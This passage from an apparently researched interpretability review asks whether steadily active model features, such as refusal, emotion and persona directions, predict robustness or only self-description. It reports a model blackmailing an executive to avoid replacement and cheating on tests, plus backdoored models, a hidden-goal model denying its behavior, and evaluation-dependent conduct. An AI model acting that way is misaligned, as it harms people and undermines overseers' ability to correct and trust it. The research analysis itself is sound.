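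In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation between the two models' vulnerabilities from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Two models from the same pretraining run reach about 0.98. Across all 12 pairs, the edit closed 49% of the gap to that level. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike than before. Differences in the refusal signal as large as those that occur naturally therefore seem to cause a good part of the difference between models in which jailbreaks work.

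Another of their experiments bears more directly on steady activity. They added the same amount of the refusal direction on every prompt in one model, at the last token before the reply and throughout the answer:

| Amount added, in standard deviations | Average share of responses that did not refuse |
|---|---|
| −2 | 74.1% |
| 0 | 48.4% |
| +2 | 21.4% |

The average fell at every intermediate step tested. Adding or removing half a standard deviation hardly changed the relative vulnerability of the prompts, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the unedited model. A small constant boost thus made the model refuse more often overall, but it remained most vulnerable to the same prompts.

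The percentages are too high. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of responses by hand, they agreed with only about half of the classifier's judgments that a model had not refused. The experiment also used only harmful prompts, which is a more serious limitation. Adding a refusal direction can make models refuse harmless requests too, so part of the gain may come from models refusing indiscriminately. The fine-tuning in *HARC* avoided this problem by making the trigger more reliable instead.

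### Steady features that give false reassurance

How steadily a feature stays active doesn't indicate whether its effect is good. The bias feature in the hidden-goal model was as steady as one would want an honesty feature to be, but it contributed to misconduct.

A harmful feature's inactivity can also mislead. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to act evil only when a trigger appears. Without the trigger, its behavior and its projection onto an "evil" persona vector stayed near normal. With the trigger, the projection rose and tracked how strongly the model showed the trait. Someone who measured this model only in ordinary conversations would find it steady and well behaved.

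### Desperation, calm and blackmail

A temporary state can also drive misconduct in a model without such training. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time.

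They then steered the model with its emotion vectors throughout the scenario, at 5% of the average length of an activation. They did the same on a programming task whose speed requirement the model could meet only by exploiting a pattern in the tests. The effects were large in both cases:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
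| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly toward it.

A low blackmail rate didn't always mean better behavior. When the researchers suppressed "calm" twice as strongly, the model often told the whole company about the affair, which does not count as blackmail. Strong steering toward "angry" had a similar result. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while steering away from "nervous" made it more common, so unpleasant emotions didn't always increase blackmail. The model also expressed fewer moral doubts when steered away from "nervous".

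The researchers held each vector at a raised level throughout these experiments, so the results show what the directions can do under constant steering but don't test the effect of a brief state. The evidence about timing comes from transcripts without steering. In one, the "desperate" vector was strongly active while the model reasoned toward blackmail, then its activation dropped when the model answered a friendly email from the chief executive. The researchers also compared six versions of the scenario, with 50 attempts at each. The versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activation, even before the model began its answer. But six versions is a small sample, and the wording of each could have affected both the activation and the behavior, as with the role prompts.

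Together, the results make it plausible that a short rise in one feature can cause a model to misbehave. Averaging the feature's activity over the whole conversation could hide such a rise, and the text may not reveal it either. When steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat on the programming task, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

The same experiments give some support to the idea that steady activity protects against misaligned behavior. Constantly pushing the model toward "calm" eliminated blackmail in this scenario. However, the researchers had to apply this push themselves, since they found no emotional state that the model maintains on its own.

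### How to test the claim across models

If steady activity makes models more robust, models with a higher baseline should resist attacks better than similar models with a lower one. As of early December 2026, no study appears to have tested this. Chang and colleagues come closest, but $L$ is unaffected by constant gaps between models, and in their transplant they measured each model's projections relative to its own average.

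Their 150 models would be well suited to this test. All were trained on the same safety data, their weights are public, and their robustness varies. After correction for the classifier's errors, the share of jailbreak responses that were not refusals ranged from 21% to 36%.

The main difficulty is finding a common scale, because the models' refusal directions are nearly perpendicular to one another and their activations may differ in size. One solution is to compare each model's refusal direction with random directions in the same model. For model $i$, let $\mu_i^{\text{ord}}$ be the average projection onto the refusal direction over ordinary chats about recipes, code and the like, and $\mu_i^{\text{harm}}$ the average over plainly harmful requests. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation, over several hundred random directions, of the average projection on the ordinary chats. The baseline and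 the triggered rise are then

$$B_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{ord}}}{s_i}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{harm}} - \mu_i^{\text{ord}}}{s_i}$$

and a regression can separate their contributions to the share of jailbreaks that the model refuses, $R_i$:

$$R_i = \alpha + \beta B_i + \gamma T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A clearly positive $\beta$ would mean that steady activity predicts robustness even among models with equally strong triggered responses. If only $\gamma$ were positive, only the triggered response would predict robustness. Researchers should run the same regression on refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also look robust.

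Two models from the same pretraining run are too similar to count as independent, so the effective sample is at most 75. A sample of 75 is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.32 four times out of five. Comparing only three models would provide little evidence, because they would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

If $\beta$ were positive, the next step would be to add a constant amount of the refusal direction to the models with low baselines. If they became as robust as the regression predicts, without refusing more harmless requests, a higher baseline would probably be a cause of robustness. If they didn't, the baseline would instead indicate some other difference between training runs.

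In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide better material on honesty and other values. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in which about 10% of the documents contained short first-person reflections by an assistant with specified values. Some models saw these reflections from the start of pretraining and others only near the end. All then received the same post-training.

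The models that saw the reflections from the start followed the specified values more closely and chose the riskier option less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. But those that saw them only near the end resisted jailbreaks at least as well. A single baseline number would rank these models in only one order, so it couldn't predict both outcomes. Anyone testing whether steady activity predicts alignment therefore has to specify which kind of aligned behavior they are measuring.

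Refusal also depended more on the chat format than performance on the value tests did. When Minder and colleagues replaced the special token that opens the Assistant's turn with the ordinary word "assistant", refusals broke down in all of the models, while performance on the value tests hardly changed. They did not measure any feature's baseline, but their models and checkpoints are public. If features explain the difference, removing the special token should weaken the features behind refusal but leave those behind the models' values active.

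## Whether steady activity shows only how a model represents itself

A feature that is active in every conversation might influence what the Assistant does, or it might only be part of the model's picture of who the Assistant is. In the second case, a constantly active honesty feature would be like the word "honest" in a novelist's notes on a character. No experiment so far cleanly separates the two possibilities. A model's self-descriptions and conduct often change together, but either can change while the other stays much the same. A good argument can also be made that, when a model is trained to play a character, its picture of that character helps produce its conduct.

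### Four meanings of self-modeling

People use "self-modeling" for several things that call for different evidence:

| What the model does | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the Assistant as a character | It expects an AI helper in a story to be polite | The same features are active on text about assistants, whoever is speaking |
| Represents the current speaker as that character | Asked who it is, it names its developer | Changing the feature changes the answer to "Who are you?" |
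| Knows its own tendencies | It says that it takes risks, and it does | The description changes when the tendency changes, though no text reveals the tendency |
| Has those tendencies | It picks the risky bet | Its choices on tasks that never ask about the model |

A feature that is active in every dialogue could reflect how the model represents the Assistant as a character, how it describes itself, or how it tends to behave, because the chat format always signals that the Assistant is about to speak. A base model that reads a chatbot transcript needs only to represent the character. The model with a hidden goal tended to exploit reward-model biases but denied it, so its behavior and its self-description disagreed.

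### Chatbots, robots and ghosts

Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues found active across a wide variety of chat prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to represent dialogue or chatbots, which supports the self-modeling reading. They held the most reliably active of these, the one for dialogue and assistants, at minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was. The reply still offered help, but it described the model as "a person who is here to help you" rather than an AI made by Anthropic.

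Templeton and colleagues also asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" The features that responded most strongly included ones for robots, ghosts, entrapment, characters who realize they are fictional, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. These features seem to reflect ideas about AI much more than how the model behaves. But the researchers had filtered out features that were also active on a question about the weather, so the remaining ones were triggered by questions about the model rather than constantly active.

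Self-descriptions can draw on the same ideas. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and gave an ordinary, helpful answer. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. Someone who took the description at face value would have inferred a tendency that the answer itself showed no sign of.

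### Identity and conduct on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis affects how a model identifies itself. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because models usually adopt these roles but still describe themselves as AIs. They combined four system prompts for each role with five introspective questions, such as "What is your name?", and steered the models away from the Assistant by different amounts. Another language model classified each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical speaker.

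Without steering, Qwen 3 32B answered as an economist that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models took on new identities more often when steered away from the Assistant:

| Model | Identities it took on when steered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | The most likely to leave the Assistant, with human and nonhuman identities about equally common |
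| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman identities, rarely human ones |
| Qwen 3 32B | The most likely to claim to be human, often with an invented life history |

The axis therefore affects which character the model presents as the speaker. But every system prompt in this test offered another role, so steering may have made the models more willing to follow the prompt instead of removing an identity. Templeton and colleagues' result avoids this ambiguity because their prompt suggested no role, but they report it for only one question. A model that claims to have been born in São Paulo is also answering falsely, so the test measures conduct as well as identity.

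Other results also link the axis to behavior. Steering toward the Assistant end reduces harmful answers. "Transparent" and "grounded" are among the traits most associated with that end, while "subversive" and "dramatic" are associated with the opposite end. The axis seems to be linked to helpfulness before it is linked to being an AI, since it already promotes helpful human characters in base models.

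The axis seems to reflect both which character the model plays and how it behaves, but the two can vary separately. Under activation capping, Qwen kept its role as an insider-trading broker but refused the unethical requests, and the angel and demon roles have similar positions on the axis but differ in harm. The depth of the intervention may explain part of the capping result. Lu and colleagues steered a middle layer in the role test but capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen, so earlier layers might have settled which character was speaking before capping could affect the answer.

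### Current speaker and other speaker

The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguish the current speaker from the other party, whoever they are. If the model had a special representation of itself, one would expect it to distinguish the Assistant's states from everyone else's. To find these directions, the researchers assigned separate emotions to a human and an Assistant, such as an excited human and a melancholy Assistant, and had a model write dialogues between them. For each emotion, they then computed four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turns they measured it on.

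The direction for the Assistant's emotion on its own turns matched the direction for the human's emotion on the human's turns, and the two directions for the party who wasn't speaking also matched each other. This pattern held even when the researchers gave the parties generic names and presented the dialogue as a story told by the Assistant. A representation reserved for the Assistant should instead have given similar directions for the Assistant's emotion on both parties' turns.

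Templeton and colleagues mention a similar finding about a model of the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features that marked squares as black or white, but the model instead represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. This may simply be an efficient way to represent two parties that take turns.

These results weaken the idea that a model has a separate, always-active inner self, at least for emotions. Identity may be different, since *Many Are My Names* found a feature for Gemma's identity as a Google language model. Marks and colleagues also caution that representations a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it learns in post-training, in which case researchers could easily overlook a special self-representation.

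Representations that are not specific to the Assistant, such as the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors, can still affect what the Assistant says it wants. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the choices to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then steered the model with each vector on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

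### Models that describe their training

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported in *Tell me about yourself* that fine-tuned models could describe behaviors they had learned from examples, although nobody had trained them to give the descriptions. Conduct and self-description changed together. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. They used three of the original tasks: choosing risky bets, writing insecure code, and getting a user to say a secret word without saying it first. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched the training:

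| Change to the model | Risky bets | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, limited to one direction | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One vector therefore changed the models' self-descriptions about as well as fine-tuning did. The scores cover only what the models said about themselves, so they don't show whether the vector changed their behavior to the same degree.

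These steering results don't establish self-knowledge. A vector that makes the concept of risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose risky bets and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without the model representing any fact about itself. The vectors for risky bets and insecure code were also nearly unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied a vector from one task to the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers matched. This would be expected if each vector promotes its own subject, but it could also mean that the model stores separate facts about itself. A useful control would be to ask the steered model about a cautious friend. If it described the friend as a risk-taker too, the vector would be changing more than the model's self-description.

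*Looking Inward* (2024) provides stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Models trained to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when their behavior did. But a model's behavior can also change without its self-reports changing. In Wang, Engels and colleagues' backdoor experiment, fine-tuning taught the model to act on a trigger but not to report that it had a backdoor.

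### Reports of injected concepts

A model's self-description can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For example, a model may call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four criteria for introspection. The description must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just being pushed to say a related word.

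Lindsey added vectors for particular words to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push toward agreement does not explain the result. Base models reported an injected thought no more often with an injection than without one.

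In some failures, the model denied detecting an injected concept even as the concept affected its answer. With the vector for "ocean" added, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another of Lindsey's experiments changed how a model described its own output while keeping the output the same. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model's next reply called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activations before that word, the next reply accepted the word as intentional. This was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word both times. The model's explanation depended on its earlier activations, not on what caused the output.

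*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of how models detect injected concepts. An injected concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that promote the answer "No". As with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model gives a default response unless something inhibits it. The circuit was absent from the base model and seems to develop when post-training teaches a model to prefer some responses over others. Detection was strongest when the model was playing an assistant. Removing the refusal direction substantially improved detection, so an ordinary "No" may understate what the model can detect.

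Two other studies give more reasons to distrust the reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the signal of an injection appears in the middle layers and then drops sharply in the last ones. The paper suggests that post-training might discourage unusual claims, pretraining text might make them unlikely, or the questions might be too unfamiliar, but it tests none of these explanations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect that something unusual happened but don't reliably identify it, and make up concepts instead. A feature could therefore be constantly active without the model reporting it, and a confident report might not match any active feature.

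### Claims of consciousness

Claims about consciousness are an extreme case because nobody can check them. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models to keep focusing on their own focus, then asked what the direct experience was, if any. Six reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% to 2% under the control prompts. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one every time even without that first instruction.

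They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with six sparse autoencoder features related to deception and role-play. After the same preparation, they asked it to answer honestly whether it was conscious. It nearly always said yes when they suppressed any of the features, and said yes much less often when they amplified one.

Most chat models learn in post-training to deny having experiences, so suppressing the features may only have weakened that learned response, rather than made the model honest about being conscious. A "yes" could also come from the human text a model draws on. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 52-billion-parameter model endorsed the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90% to 95% consistency, both before and after fine-tuning. The consciousness question measures only what the model claims, so it can't show whether the model's conduct changed too.

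Fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing that. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and others trained models on text containing claims of consciousness, in a study separate from *HARC*. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory, though none of this was in the training text. They remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so their ordinary conduct apparently changed much less than their self-description.

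However, "cooperative" may be too broad a category. *When AI Says It Feels* trained several models on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. It separately measured how readily they committed to an answer, how accurate they were when the user had stated an opinion, how often they sided with the user, and how readily they changed their answers under pressure. These measures did not rise and fall together across the models, so an average of them could stay the same while particular kinds of conduct changed.

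### When representing the character produces the conduct

Marks and colleagues' account of post-training challenges the distinction between how a model represents itself and how it behaves. On their account, the model represents the Assistant much as it represents a character in a story, and uses that representation to predict what the Assistant will say next. If it represents the Assistant as honest, honest sentences become more probable. The feature would then both describe the character and help cause its behavior.

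The best evidence for this comes from training that changes only the description. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and others trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

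Both experiments involved fairly simple habits, and honesty under pressure might be harder to produce through description alone. But Tice and others found a broader effect, which Marks and colleagues also cite. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the final assistant behave correspondingly better or worse.

But the Assistant's tendencies can also affect the output when the model is writing someone else's words. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the human offers Claude one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and stopped the message just before the result. When heads led to the task Claude preferred, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many variants, while the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

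Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network has no goals of its own and only simulates the character. A steady representation of the Assistant as honest would then be good evidence of how the model behaves, provided the model also acts on it. At the other extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor would. The honesty feature could then stay active while the network deceived the user. They also describe a middle case, in which the network has learned to switch between characters to achieve something, such as keeping users engaged. The features might then represent each character accurately without explaining why the network chose it.

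### Separating description from conduct

To find out what a steady feature represents, researchers could change a model's self-description while holding its conduct fixed, and then do the reverse. Suppose the trait is a willingness to take risks, and that four copies of a cautious model receive the same amount of training:

| | Chooses safe bets | Chooses risky bets |
|---|---|---|
| Calls itself cautious | Copy 1 | Copy 3 |
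| Calls itself a risk-taker | Copy 2 | Copy 4 |

Copy 2 would learn from statements such as "I take risks" mixed with examples of safe choices, and copy 3 from the opposite mixture. The researchers would then measure the feature's average projection on unrelated conversations, such as ones about recipes or code.

Copies 2 and 3 are difficult to interpret because both describe themselves falsely, and this mismatch might itself change the feature. Let $S$ be 1 if the copy calls itself a risk-taker, and let $C$ be 1 if it chooses risky bets. If the mismatch adds the same amount $\iota$ in both copies, the feature's level is

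$$a(S,C) = \mu + \alpha S + \beta C + \iota\,\mathbf{1}[S \neq C]$$

where $\mu$ is its level in copy 1, $\alpha$ is the effect of the description and $\beta$ is the effect of the conduct. Four measurements are enough to find all four unknowns. In particular,

$$\alpha+\beta = a(1,1)-a(0,0), \qquad \alpha-\beta = a(1,0)-a(0,1)$$

Suppose the levels in copies 1 to 4 are 2, 6.5, 3.5 and 6. Then $\alpha + \beta = 4$ and $\alpha - \beta = 3$, so the description adds 3.5 and the conduct only 0.5. This feature would mostly track how the model describes itself. Comparing only copies 1 and 3 would suggest a conduct effect of 1.5, because the mismatch adds 1. With real models, each of the four copies would need several training runs to show that the differences are larger than expected by chance.

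These levels show what the feature tracks but not what it causes. To test its effects, the researchers would also have to steer the original model along the feature's direction and measure its choices and its self-descriptions on separate prompts. If only the descriptions changed, the feature would be a self-model in the narrow sense. If both changed, the result would fit Marks and colleagues' account, but a general risk concept could also produce it, so the researchers would again need to ask the question about the cautious friend.

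Their account also implies that copy 2 would be hard to create, because learning to call itself a risk-taker should push the model toward risky bets. The number of safe examples needed to prevent this would be a useful measure of how strongly the model's behavior depends on how it describes itself.
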